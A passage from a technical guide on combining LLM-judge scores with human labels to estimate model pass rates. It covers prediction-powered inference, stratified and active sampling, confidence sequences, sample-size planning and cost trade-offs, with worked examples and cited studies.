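BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, and the two versions of COMET were trained on human ratings. From COMET-20 to COMET-22, ρ² rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5, but the gain rose only from 1.04–1.10 to 1.10–1.16. When scoring single systems, the metrics in the 2018 experiment typically gave gains of 1.08 to 1.15, while the best of the newer translation metrics reach 1.2 to 1.5.

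Newer metrics were not always better. On the 2023 English–Chinese data, CometKiwi, which was available by 2022, had a ρ² of 0.186, while MetricX-23 and XCOMET-XXL, both introduced in 2023, had 0.061 and 0.053. The newer metrics may have suited other kinds of human scores better, since the 2023 datasets used overall ratings and the 2022 datasets used marked errors.

GEMBA, which prompts a general language model, ranked between 14th and 17th on the three datasets that included it and saved roughly half as many labels as the best specialised metric. But it is a few years old, and a current model might do much better with the same instructions.

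The evidence on recent language-model judges is harder to interpret. Claude 3 Sonnet had an implied ρ² of 0.38 on product search, while the newer GPT-5.2 had only 0.03 on votes about GPT-4-1106-Preview. The two cases also differ in task, pass rate and noise in the human labels, and together these differences clearly affect ρ² more than using a newer model does. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that judges have become worse.

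Lee and colleagues compared seven judges on the same Chatbot Arena votes, and the stronger judges came closer to a ρ² of 0.5. Better models therefore seem to raise ρ² on a fixed task, but so far not enough to double the value of the human labels on this task. Noise in the votes may explain part of the remaining gap.

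## Gains measured when judge scores decide which items humans label

In the experiments so far, humans labelled a random sample and the judge scores only corrected the estimate afterwards. A team that runs the judge first can also use the scores to choose which outputs humans label. This can also raise the effective sample size, but it draws on the same information as PPI, so one can't simply multiply the two gains.

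### Stratified sampling step by step

Stratified sampling has three steps:

1. Group the outputs by judge score.
2. Label a random selection of outputs within each group.
3. Average the human labels in each group, and weight each average by the group's share of all outputs.

The team's judge passed 3,348 of the 5,000 outputs (67%) and failed 1,652 (33%). If the team divides its 200 labels in the same proportions, humans label 134 outputs that the judge passed and 66 that it failed. Suppose the humans pass 81.8% of the first group and 17.6% of the second, the same rates as before. The estimated human pass rate is then 0.67 × 81.8% + 0.33 × 17.6%, or 60.6%.

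This estimate and its precision match those of tuned PPI, so the 200 labels are again worth 317. Stratified sampling prevents the chance imbalance in the judge's verdicts that tuned PPI corrects after labelling. Applying PPI within the groups would add nothing, because every output in a group has the same verdict.

Stratified sampling also has no weight λ to estimate, which helps when labels are scarce. With unlimited judge scores and 20 labels, 13 in one group and 7 in the other, the gain is 1.62. The normal-data formula for PPI++ gave 1.45 with the same number of labels.

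### How many labels each group should get

Labels are most useful in large groups and in groups where the human verdict is hard to predict. The best allocation, which statisticians call Neyman allocation, is:

**labels in a group = n × (group size × standard deviation in the group) / (sum of the same product over all groups)**

The standard deviation is that of the human labels within the group. If the estimate also applies a judge correction there, it is the standard deviation of the residual, y − λf. (Kim uses a rule of this kind in a planning example with two groups.)

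For the team's judge, the two standard deviations are 0.386 and 0.381, so dividing the labels by group size is already close to ideal. The rule matters much more when failures are rare. Take the earlier judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, and a model that passes 98% of the time:

| Judge's verdict | Share of outputs | Real failures in the group | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation |
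|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 88.4% | 0.23% | 0.048 | 0.042 |
| Fail | 11.6% | 15.5% | 0.362 | 0.042 |

The products are equal, so each group should get half of the labels, although one is almost eight times as large as the other. With unlimited judge scores, 200 labels are then worth:

| Labels for passed outputs | Labels for failed outputs | n_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 177 | 23 | 226 |
| 100 | 100 | 556 |
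| 10 | 190 | 106 |

The best allocation gives a gain of 2.8, compared with at most 1.14 when humans label a random sample. It also exceeds the factor-of-two limit for judges no better than the model, because that limit assumes random labelling. But the last row shows that a team that trusts the judge's passes and labels only ten of them does worse than it would with 200 random labels and no judge.

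Even with the best allocation, 100 labelled outputs that the judge passed have an 80% chance of containing no real failures. The observed variance in that group is then zero, and the usual confidence interval is too narrow. If one is a failure, it adds 0.9 percentage points to an estimated failure rate of about 2%.

### Stratification and correction use the same information

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Effective Hybrid Evaluation of Language Models* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches. Its method, StratPPI, lets the weight on the judge differ between groups and uses the judge's predicted outcomes to allocate labels. Comparing a combined method like this with plain PPI can't show whether an improvement comes from the grouping, the allocation or the correction.

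Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested the parts separately on four datasets. Three contain human preferences between pairs of answers. The judges for these were Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Qwen3.8-27B, and each judge's score for a pair is the average of its scores for the two answer orders. The fourth dataset, AttributedQA, has 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems. Its human labels record whether the cited evidence supports the answer, and its judge scores come from the automatic checker AutoAIS.

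In the main experiments, humans labelled a quarter of each pool. The researchers sorted the items into ten groups by judge score, or ten within each existing category such as code or science questions. They divided the labels among the groups in proportion to group size and averaged them without correction. The baseline used the same number of human labels without grouping by score.

| Preference data | Items | Human labels | Baseline error ÷ stratified error, Mistral | Same, Qwen | Gain, Mistral | Gain, Qwen |
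|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 648 | 162 | 1.23 | 1.40 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| Chatbot Arena | 2,870 | 717 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| HelpSteer3 | 2,017 | 504 | 1.42 | 1.62 | 1.29 | 1.40 |

Error here means mean squared error. The gains are calculated from the error ratios but are smaller than those ratios because they account for the finite-population correction. On AttributedQA, the gain was 1.3 for the RTR + rerank system and 2.0 for the Post-7 system. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the judge scores at random, so it came from the information in the scores.

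Correction alone did about as well as stratification alone. Across eight combinations of preference target and judge, a linear correction without score groups reduced the mean squared error by 5% to 38%, and stratification without correction reduced it by 7% to 38%.

Adding a linear correction after stratifying into ten groups helped little. Even the best possible correction, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the error by only another 1.0% to 3.5% on the preference data and 1.5% to 5.3% on AttributedQA. Items in the same group have similar scores, so differences in score explain little of the remaining variation in human labels. In practice, a team must estimate the correction, and on the preference data, estimating a separate weight for each group increased the error by 3% to 9%.

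Using more groups can increase the error. With 100 labels on HelpSteer3, ten groups in each of its four categories left 30 of the 40 groups with only two labels each. Five groups per category gave a lower error than ten with the Qwen judge.

### When the judge's confidence is a poor guide

Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation of the human labels in each group, which nobody knows before labelling. Liu and colleagues followed StratPPI in estimating it from the judge's probabilities. Human labels should vary a lot among answers that the judge gives a 50% chance of being supported, and hardly at all among those it gives 99%.

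Compared with proportional allocation, this reduced the error for 13 of the 19 AttributedQA systems. The change in error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. On the preference data, it ranged from a 7% reduction to a 4% increase.

The largest reduction was for the RTR-2 system. Humans gave identical labels to all the answers in its five lowest-scoring groups, so labels were more useful in other groups. The largest increase was for Post + rerank. AutoAIS rated the answers in the top-scoring group as almost certain to be supported, but humans judged only 77% of them to be supported. The rule cut that group's labels from 25 to five, even though human judgments of its answers varied considerably.

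Overconfidence caused much of the harm. When the researchers made the judge's probabilities more extreme, the error increased in 26 of 27 cases. Making them less extreme reduced the error in 20. This doesn't prove that better calibration helps, because less extreme probabilities also move the design closer to proportional allocation.

A team could instead estimate the variation from a pilot, a first batch of human labels. In the AttributedQA experiments, the pilot used about a fifth of the 250 labels, and its results guided how the rest were allocated. For all 19 systems, this allocation gave a higher error than one based only on judge scores. Averaging the two allocations gave a lower error than the score-based one for 17 systems, typically by about 7%, but it helped in only one of the eight preference cases.

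Pilot labels can also bias the result. If the first few labels in a group happen to agree, the group looks predictable and gets few additional labels. Those unusual labels then keep a large share of the weight in the group's average. With the averaged allocation, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

### Active sampling and inverse-probability weights

Active sampling gives each item its own probability of getting a human label instead of grouping items first. Zrnic and Candès developed the approach in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024). Items that the judge is likely to get wrong get a higher probability, so a simple average of the selected labels would be biased.

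Inverse-probability weighting removes this bias. If an item has a probability π of being labelled, its label counts 1/π times. An output with a 10% chance therefore counts ten times when it is selected and zero times otherwise, which averages to once. Adding the judge gives:

estimate = average over all judged items of [λf + w × (y − λf)]

Here w is 1/π for labelled items and 0 for the others. For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased as long as every item has some chance of being labelled and the team knows that chance. The best labelling probability for each item is proportional to the square root of its expected squared judge error.

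Very small probabilities are dangerous. Suppose the team's judge is wrong on 50 of the 2,500 outputs it is most confident about, and on 850 of the other 2,500. That is still an 18% error rate overall. The team uses the full judge weight, λ = 1, and can afford 200 labels on average:

| Chance of a label, confident half | Chance of a label, other half | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 2.9 points |
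| 1.6% | 6.4% | 2.5 points |
| 0.1% | 7.9% | 4.9 points |

The second row is the best allocation for these two error rates. In the last row, the standard error is larger than the 3.4 points from 200 random human labels alone. Each labelled output from the confident half counts 1,000 times, so one judge error found there moves the estimate by 1,000/5,000, or 20 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the sample contains none of the 50 judge errors in that half, and the team sees no sign of the problem. Setting a minimum labelling probability limits how far one error can move the estimate.

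### Politeness, stance and media bias

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2025), Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues tested active sampling on 5,480 online requests labelled for politeness, 2,300 headlines about global warming labelled for stance, and 2,000 news articles labelled for political bias. GPT-4o labelled each text and output a probability that the label was correct. As human labels arrived, a separate model learned to predict GPT-4o's errors from these probabilities, and its predictions determined which texts humans labelled next.

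The table shows what 500 human labels were worth, averaged over 100 trials. The baseline uses only human labels, with every text equally likely to be selected. Coverage is the share of 90% intervals that contained the value calculated from all the human labels.

| Quantity estimated | n_eff, active sampling and tuned weight | n_eff, random sampling and λ = 1 | Coverage, active | Coverage, GPT-4o alone |
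|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link between hedging and politeness | 650 | 416 | 95% | 52% |
| Link between words like "we" and politeness | 2,097 | 460 | 94% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and stance | 1,013 | 569 | 96% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning articles | 650 | 603 | 97% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning articles | 819 | 806 | 91% | 90% |

For the two politeness measures, a text's chance of being labelled also depended on whether it contained the words being studied and how much it could affect the result. If few texts contain those words, labelling more of the texts that do improves the estimate even without a judge, so the largest figure, 2,097, is not mainly a measure of how good the judge was.

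The last two rows are the closest to estimating a model's pass rate. Their gains were 1.30 and 1.64, but random sampling with an untuned weight already gave 1.21 and 1.61, so active sampling and tuning together added only about 8% and 2%. The experiment doesn't separate their effects because it didn't test random sampling with a tuned weight.

Of the three tasks, GPT-4o agreed with humans most on stance, with a kappa of 0.57. Yet using its stance labels alone gave a result in the wrong direction, and none of the intervals contained the true value.

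When Gligorić and colleagues also added random noise to GPT-4o's stated probabilities for the stance task, the gain shrank but stayed positive. They warn that badly chosen probabilities can make the estimate worse than using human labels alone. Tuning λ prevents a poor judge from harming the estimate through the correction, but not through the choice of items for humans to label.

### A gain over random sampling may not be a gain over stratification

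Liu and colleagues compared active sampling with the simple stratified average on AttributedQA, with a budget of 250 labels per system. They tested active statistical inference (ASI) and RobustASI, which uses a small pilot to decide how much to even out the sampling probabilities.

| Method | Baseline | Systems with lower error than the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| RobustASI | The same method with equal probabilities | 18 of 19 |
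| RobustASI | Human labels stratified by judge score | 4 of 19 |
| ASI | Human labels stratified by judge score | 7 of 19 |

A team would usually do better with ten score groups and no correction than with RobustASI, although RobustASI looks clearly better than the first baseline. Its fixed judge weight of 1 may explain part of this disadvantage, but ASI tunes its weight and still lost for 12 systems. RobustASI also controls only the expected number of labels, and the actual number exceeded 250 in about 48% of runs.

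For this reason, the gains in Gligorić and colleagues' table can't be compared directly with a gain over stratified labelling. A new method that lowers error by 20% relative to a random sample is worse than stratification if stratification lowers it by 30%.

### Choosing comparisons for a leaderboard

Allocating labels by a judge's confidence can reduce error on most systems but still make the best one harder to identify. With 250 labels per system, allocation based on AutoAIS's confidence chose the best AttributedQA system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for proportional allocation. With 100 labels, the rates were 85.8% and 89.9%. The best system, RTR + rerank, was one of the few for which confidence-based allocation increased the mean squared error, in this case by 51%.

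Public leaderboards add a complication because they often use earlier votes to decide which models users compare next. For example, they may show more comparisons between closely ranked models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPI to this setting with a method called PP-Rank.

Such rankings often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference in scores. If real preferences don't fit this pattern exactly, the pairs that users compare most often have the most influence on the ranking, and a different sampling policy can produce a different ranking even with unlimited votes. PP-Rank weights each vote by the inverse of its pair's selection probability, so every pair has equal influence. It also tunes a separate judge weight for each pair.

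In large samples, PP-Rank's total variance is never higher than that of the same kind of estimate from human votes alone. A better judge reduces the random sampling needed for a given precision. But Sargent and colleagues prove that if the judge is imperfect, some random sampling must continue for standard estimates to remain reliable.

In simulations with artificial data, PP-Rank reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% at the same precision. The method can also save money by choosing model pairs that are cheaper to run, so a 53% lower cost does not mean 53% fewer human labels.

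### Stopping as soon as the estimate is precise enough

Active sampling often happens in batches, so a team may want to check the confidence interval as labels arrive and stop when it is narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't guarantee 95% coverage under this rule, because the team has many chances to stop when the interval happens to miss the true value.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals constructed so that there is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however long labelling continues. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines confidence sequences with judge scores and active sampling.

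Their method tests every possible pass rate, such as 60%, with an imaginary gambler who starts with $1 and bets against that rate. If 60% is the true rate, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method keeps the pass rates for which the gambler has less than $20. Inverse-probability weights keep the bets fair when some items are more likely than others to get a human label.

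The method uses the judge scores to estimate how uncertain each item's human label is, then sets the item's chance of being labeled in proportion to that uncertainty. A minimum probability prevents extreme weights. If every human label is equally uncertain, the method has no advantage over random selection.

On Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval 10 percentage points wide. The best competing method, RASI, needed about 1,100, so the gain is 1.26 relative to RASI, not to random human labels.

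The stronger guarantee requires many more human labels. If the sample size is fixed in advance, a conventional 95% interval of the same width needs at most about 384 random human labels and no judge. A 99% interval needs at most about 664.

The theory also predicts that the confidence sequence will be about 1.9 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval after 5,000 judged items. The ordinary interval includes a pass rate if its squared distance from the estimate, in standard errors, is below 3.84. For the confidence sequence, the cutoff is roughly 2 × ln(20) + ln(number of judged items), ignoring constant terms, which is about 14.5 after 5,000 items. Using the method's three estimating equations separately, instead of combining them into one bet, would raise the cutoff to about 32.

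A team that can choose its sample size in advance should therefore use an ordinary interval. The confidence sequence is useful when the team needs to decide during labelling whether to continue.

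## Choosing how many items to label and how many to judge

A team planning an evaluation usually starts from the precision it wants and has to work out how many human labels that takes. It can find that number by solving the n_eff formula for n.

### Solving the formula for the number of labels

Let n* be the number of human labels the evaluation would need without a judge, and T the total number of judged items, n + N. The combined estimate must have an effective sample size of n*, so:

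1/n* = (1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/T

**n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/T)**

Suppose a team expects a pass rate of about 80% and wants a 95% interval that extends 3 percentage points on each side. With human labels alone, it would need n* = 1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20/0.03², or 683 labels. If it also has 5,000 judged outputs and a judge with ρ² = 0.5, it needs 0.5/(1/683 − 0.5/5,000), or 367 human labels.

| ρ² | T = 1,000 | T = 2,000 | T = 5,000 | Unlimited |
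|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 633 | 587 | 562 | 547 |
| 0.4 | 564 | 475 | 434 | 410 |
| 0.5 | 519 | 412 | 367 | 342 |
| 0.7 | 393 | 270 | 227 | 205 |
| 0.9 | 178 | 99 | 78 | 69 |

The last column is n* × (1 − ρ²), the minimum for each judge. T must also be at least n*, because with fewer than 683 outputs the team would miss its target even if humans labelled all of them.

The table also shows that, with 5,000 outputs, raising ρ² from 0.5 to 0.7 saves 140 labels. That improvement is worth making only if it takes no more work than collecting 140 labels. Kim similarly argues that trying to improve agreement makes little sense without a target n*.

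The expected pass rate affects both n* and ρ². The judge in the running example has a ρ² of 0.385 at a pass rate of 60% and 0.34 at 80%. If the pass rate is 80% and there are 5,000 outputs, the correct ρ² gives 476 labels, whereas keeping the 60% value gives 444. A team with no idea of the pass rate can use 50%, which gives the largest n*, 1,068.

The calculations above apply when the team wants the pass rate of a wider population. If it only cares about these 5,000 outputs, the finite-population correction lowers n* to 601, and using the judge with ρ² = 0.5 lowers the number of labels needed to 320.

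### Planning a test instead of an interval

Teams often want to detect a change, such as a drop in the pass rate after an update. A 95% interval with a 3-point margin is too wide for detecting a 3-point change reliably, because half of all estimates would fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore plan for power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power to detect a change of size Δ from a known value:

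n* = Var(y) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

Detecting a 3-point change from 80% would take about 1,400 human labels without a judge, roughly twice as many as the interval required. With ρ² = 0.5 and 5,000 judged outputs, it would take about 810 human labels.

Their R package, pppower, also covers comparisons of two groups, odds ratios and regression coefficients. It treats N, the number of unlabelled items, as fixed. For an average, their formula simplifies to:

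n = ½ × [n* − N + √((n* − N)² + 4 × N × n* × (1 − ρ²))]

This gives the same answer as the formula with T if N is the number of items left after labelling. In the 3-point example, N = 5,000 − 367 = 4,633 gives n = 367 again. The version with T is easier to use when the labelled items come from the same pool, since the team doesn't know N until it knows n.

One of their case studies shows why the size of the pool matters. The goal was to detect a 10-point difference between the shares of two types of pancreatic cell, which would take 785 expert labels without predictions. A model based on the activity of a single gene had a ρ² of 0.97. With only 500 unlabelled cells available, the full formula gave 325 labels, compared with about 24 under the rule of thumb that predictions reduce the labels needed by a fraction ρ². Even a perfect model would have left 285 cells to label, because the study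 needed 785 cells in total. With 2,000 unlabelled cells, about 40 labels would be enough.

In another case study, the aim was to detect a 4 mmHg shift in average blood pressure. A model that used age, sex, race and body measurements had a ρ² of 0.26. With 2,000 unlabelled people, it reduced the number of measurements needed from 187 to 142, close to the 138 that the rule of thumb gives.

### How well the planned sizes work

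Chen and colleagues checked their formulas on simulated data, with 1,000 repetitions per setting. The planned sample sizes achieved close to the intended power for targets between 60% and 90%. Most of the simulations used the true best weight λ. Estimating λ from the data instead changed the power by at most 3 percentage points in the main setting with normally distributed data.

The formulas were least accurate with very few labels. For pass/fail data with 20 labels and a judge that was right 95% of the time, the predicted power was about 10% too high. With strongly skewed scores and few labels, the gap between predicted and actual power reached 14 percentage points. The normal-data approximation became noticeably less accurate below about 25 labels.

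They also tested the plans on real data. In the cell and blood-pressure studies, power on held-out data was between 81% and 85%, against a target of 80%. This confirms the formula, but the pilots were large. The blood-pressure study, planned for 142 measurements, used a pilot of 748 people, and the cell study used a pilot of 727. A team that could label that many items for a pilot would rarely need the judge, so the tests give little evidence about planning from 30 or 50 labels.

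### Kim's examples

For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, Kim finds that 65 human ratings are enough if the judge scores 2,000 items. The formula gives 0.3/(1/200 − 0.7/2,000) ≈ 64.5, which rounds up to the same number. The study would still need at least 60 human ratings no matter how many more items the judge scored.

The large-sample formula slightly understates the requirement here. Adding the normal-data penalty for estimating a PPI++ weight (see the section on small calibration sets) raises it from 65 to about 70.

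In her other case, the team can afford 100 human ratings and wants to know how many items to judge. Solving for T gives:

T = ρ² / (1/n* − (1 − ρ²)/n) = 0.7 / (1/200 − 0.3/100) = 350

Kim gives 400 judged items, which is more than the formula requires. With that many, the team would need only 93 ratings. Her chart shows the judged total as a multiple of n*, so she may have rounded up to one.

Kim also considers a judge that is better at some kinds of items than others. She cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which the weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. In her example, the judge scores 500 items in each of two groups, with a ρ² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and n* is again 200.

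| Design | Labels, ρ² = 0.8 | Labels, ρ² = 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best allocation | 33 | 61 | 94 |
| Same rate in both groups | about 50.5 | about 50.5 | about 101 |
| A poor allocation | 150 | 45 | 195 |

The middle row follows from her variance formula, which assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups. Concentrating labels where the judge is weak saves about 7% compared with a uniform rate. Kim's largest saving across a range of designs was 12.9%, for groups with a ρ² of 0.8 and 0.1. With 0.6 and 0.3, it was barely above 2%. A wrong guess about which group needs more labels can cost far more than this, as the last row shows, so uniform sampling is a sensible default unless the difference between groups is large and well established. (Larger gains are possible when the groups come from the judge's own scores, as the previous section explains.)

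### The cheapest mix of labels and judge scores

So far, the number of judged items has been fixed. If the team can choose it, the best number depends on the costs. With a cost of c_h per human label and c_j per judge score, the total is n × c_h + T × c_j. Moving a little money from labels to judge scores reduces the ρ²/T part of the variance and increases the (1 − ρ²)/n part. At the cheapest design, the last dollar spent on each reduces the variance equally:

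(1 − ρ²)/(n² × c_h) = ρ²/(T² × c_j)

**T/n = √(ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × c_h/c_j)**

At ρ² = 0.5, if a human label costs 100 times as much as a judge's score, the team should judge ten items for every one that humans label. The best ratio grows with the square root of the cost ratio, so making the judge 100 times cheaper raises it only tenfold.

Substituting this ratio back gives the lowest cost for a given n*:

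lowest cost = n* × (√(c_h × (1 − ρ²)) + √(c_j × ρ²))²

Suppose a human label costs $5 and a judge score $0.05, roughly the costs in Martinon and colleagues' account of expert reviews. For the 80% pass rate and ρ² = 0.5:

| Outputs judged | Human labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 683 | $3,415 |
| 1,000 | 519 | $2,645 |
| 2,000 | 412 | $2,160 |
| 3,757 (best) | 376 | $2,068 |
| 5,000 | 367 | $2,085 |
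| 10,000 | 354 | $2,270 |
| 20,000 | 348 | $2,740 |

The best design costs about 40% less than using human labels alone. The total cost barely changes between 3,000 and 5,000 judged outputs, so a rough estimate of the cost ratio between a human label and a judge score is good enough. If the budget is fixed instead, $1,000 buys either 200 human labels or a mix of about 182 human labels and 1,820 judge scores, which has an effective sample size of about 331.

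*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) develops this kind of power analysis for social science, where a language model predicts how people would behave in an experiment and human subjects provide the reference. The Python package ppi_py implements it. Given a target n*, the package finds the cheapest n and N, and given a budget, it finds the pair with the largest effective sample size. If the best design needs more items than exist, the package uses the formula for n with T set to the maximum. The R package *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) divides a budget in a similar way for experiments that compare treatments.

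ppi_py also allows for the cost of obtaining an item in the first place. This matters for AI agents, since a single run can cost more than judging it. If each output in the example costs $0.45 to generate, every judged output costs $0.50 in total. The best ratio falls from 10 to about 3, and the saving from 40% to about 20%. When the outputs already exist, as in production logs, only the judge's own cost counts.

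### When the judge is too weak to pay for itself

The mix is cheaper than human labels alone if its lowest cost is below n* × c_h. For outputs that already exist, setting the two equal gives the break-even point, where r is the cost ratio c_h/c_j:

**break-even ρ² = 4r/(1 + r)²**

| A human label costs | Break-even ρ² | Saving at ρ² = 0.2 | Saving at ρ² = 0.5 | Saving at ρ² = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
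| 10 times a judge score | 0.33 | None | 13% | 47% |
| 100 times | 0.04 | 12% | 40% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 0.004 | 17% | 47% | 77% |

When judging is very cheap, the judge's scores are worth their cost at almost any correlation with the human labels. The correlation must be much higher when the judge is an expensive model that reasons at length or uses tools. This threshold leaves out the cost of building and checking the judge, which doesn't depend on the size of the study. At $5 per label, a 40% saving is worth about $1,350 on 683 labels, which might pay for a day or so of that work, but only $100 on 50 labels.

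Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best labelling rate for a judge whose scores enter with a weight of 1:

n/T = √((c_j/c_h) × MSE/(Var(y) − MSE))

MSE is the mean squared difference between judge scores and human labels. For a judge whose scores equal the expected human label, MSE is (1 − ρ²) × Var(y), so the formula based on MSE matches the one above. Otherwise MSE is larger, and any constant bias in the judge's scores adds to it. For the judge in the running example (MSE 0.18, label variance 0.24) and a cost ratio of 100, this formula gives 5.8 judged outputs per label, compared with 7.9 for the tuned estimate.

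Their formula applies when MSE is below Var(y) × c_h/(c_h + c_j). Above that limit, humans should label every item. For a recalibrated judge and a cost ratio of 10, the limit corresponds to a ρ² of 0.09, far below the break-even value of 0.33 in the table. Their value is lower because they compare only designs in which the judge scores every item, so even the all-human design includes the judge's cost. At ρ² = 0.2, their best mix would cost about 7% more than human labels alone. ppi_py compares the mix with the cost of human labels alone and drops the judge when the mix isn't cheaper.

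### Where the planning value of ρ² comes from

Every calculation above needs ρ² before the team has collected its labels. An estimate can come from an earlier evaluation or from a pilot, and Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both.

One study estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts. The expensive rater, standing in for humans, was the majority verdict of ten Gemini 1.5 Flash evaluations, and the cheap judge was a small Gemma model trained to predict those verdicts. With planning values taken from comparisons between other models, reaching a typical error of 5 points took about 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would have needed. The design also selected which items to send to the expensive rater, but on this dataset that improved little on sending items at a well-chosen fixed rate. Because the result describes how well one language model can stand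 in for another, it is a poor guide to savings on human labels.

In the other approach, the expensive rater labelled the first 200 items, and the planning values came from those labels. The cost savings persisted, but the reduction in error was smaller, partly because 200 labels are a lot for such a task. For any pass rate, 100 labels alone give a standard error of 5 points or less, so a pilot of 200 would already have more than met the earlier target.

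Values from an earlier evaluation require no new labels, but they may not apply, even after the team adjusts ρ² for the new pass rate. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) argues more broadly that when models imitate human subjects, good results on some tasks are not sufficient evidence that a model will do well on related ones. Estimating the values from a pilot on the outputs under evaluation is safer.

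### What an optimistic pilot costs

Kim warns that if a pilot overstates ρ², the study will have too few human ratings to reach its target precision. The next table shows how far it would miss if the true ρ² is 0.5 and the team has 5,000 judged outputs and wants a margin of 3 points at a pass rate of 80%.

| ρ² used for planning | Human labels | Actual n_eff | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 499 | 907 | ±2.6 points |
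| 0.5 | 367 | 684 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.7 | 227 | 434 | ±3.8 points |
| 0.9 | 78 | 154 | ±6.3 points |

The interval remains valid in every row because the team calculates it from the study's own labels. Planning with too high a value only makes the interval wider than intended.

A small pilot can greatly overestimate ρ², which makes the planned number of labels too low. Suppose a judge that is right 95% of the time happens to agree with all 30 pilot labels. ppi_py limits the estimated correlation to 1 − 1/n, which is 0.967 for 30 labels, so the estimated ρ² would be 0.93 and the study would be planned with 52 labels. At a pass rate of 80%, this judge's true ρ² is 0.73 if it is equally accurate on good and bad outputs. The study therefore needs 204 labels for a margin of 3 points, and with 52 the margin would be 5.7 points.

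Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low ρ² or checking a range of plausible values. One way to choose a low value is to take a lower confidence limit from the pilot. With Fisher's transformation and the standard error for balanced pass/fail verdicts, a limit set 0.84 standard errors below the estimate has roughly an 80% chance of lying below the true value. If 50 pilot labels give a ρ² of 0.5, this limit is 0.375, which raises the planned number of labels from 367 to 450. A pilot of 200 would reduce that number only to about 408. The 150 extra pilot labels would save only about 42 later labels, so they would be worth collecting only if the team could also use them in the final estimate.

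### Tuning the judge on the calibration labels

Using the calibration labels to improve the judge is a more serious error, because it makes the PPI correction too small. Arawjo says this includes even informal changes, such as reading the disagreements and adjusting the prompt.

Suppose the team in the running example adds many of the judge's 36 calibration errors to the prompt as worked examples. On the same 200 outputs, the judge then makes 6 false fails and 8 false passes, down from 12 and 24. On new outputs it is no better than before, so it still passes about 66% of them when the true pass rate is 60%.

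| | Tuned on separate labels | Tuned on the calibration labels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's bias on the calibration set | +6 points | +1 point |
| Judge's bias on the other 4,800 outputs | +6 points | +6 points |
| ρ² on the calibration set | 0.385 | 0.73 |
| Apparent n_eff | 317 | 666 |
| Typical estimate (truth: 60%) | 60.0% | 64.1% |
| Typical 95% interval | 54.6% to 65.4% | 60.4% to 67.8% |

Tuning the weight makes this worse, because the judge looks so accurate on the calibration set that its weight rises from 0.62 to 0.82. The interval becomes much narrower and typically misses the true pass rate. More judge scores would not help, and the final results would not show the problem.

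This example is extreme, but choosing between prompts has a similar effect. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts, each with a true error rate of 18%, and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors on 200 labels. If the prompts' errors were independent, the winner would appear to have an error rate of about 13%. Real prompts share many errors, so the gap between the apparent and true error rates would be smaller.

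The remedy is to tune on one set of labels and calibrate on another. The tuning labels can still count toward the final estimate if they are a random sample, because the human labels remain valid after the judge is tuned on them. A team can combine their average with the later corrected estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its estimated variance, as Angelopoulos and colleagues do with their first 200 labels. Suppose a team in the 3-point example tunes its judge on 50 random labels. Those count as 50 effective labels, so the rest of the study has to provide 633 effective labels. With ρ² = 0.5 and the remaining 4,950 outputs, that takes 339 fresh labels. The total is 389 labels, only 22 more than the 367 needed without a separate tuning set.

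### A planning procedure

The following steps combine Arawjo's guidelines with the formulas above.

1. **Set the target.** Choose the margin or the smallest change worth detecting, guess the pass rate, and calculate n* for human labels alone. If n* is small, label that many and skip the judge.
2. **Build the judge on separate labels, then freeze it.** The model version, the prompt and the settings must stay the same from here on.
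3. **Run a pilot.** Draw perhaps 50 outputs at random from those under evaluation, label them and estimate ρ². They must not be the labels used for tuning, which would make the judge look too good. If the team can't afford a pilot, it should calculate n for a range of values from similar judges.
4. **Calculate n with a conservative ρ².** Use the real number of available outputs for T, or the best T/n if judging more of them costs money. If the result is below about 30, label at least 30 anyway.
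5. **Draw a fresh random sample for the calibration set.** A convenience sample can have a different average judge error from the rest. For a comparison of two models on the same questions, humans must label both answers to each selected question, and the ρ² in the formula is the one for the differences.
6. **Estimate everything again from the fresh labels.** The final interval, ρ² and n_eff should all come from the calibration set, with no values carried over from the plan.

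Fresh labels in step 5 also help because the pilot results affect the size of the study. If the pilot labels happen to match the judge unusually well, the team plans a smaller study, and reusing those labels would make them a larger share of the calibration set. Keeping the pilot as a separate human-only estimate, and combining it afterwards like the tuning labels, avoids most of this problem.

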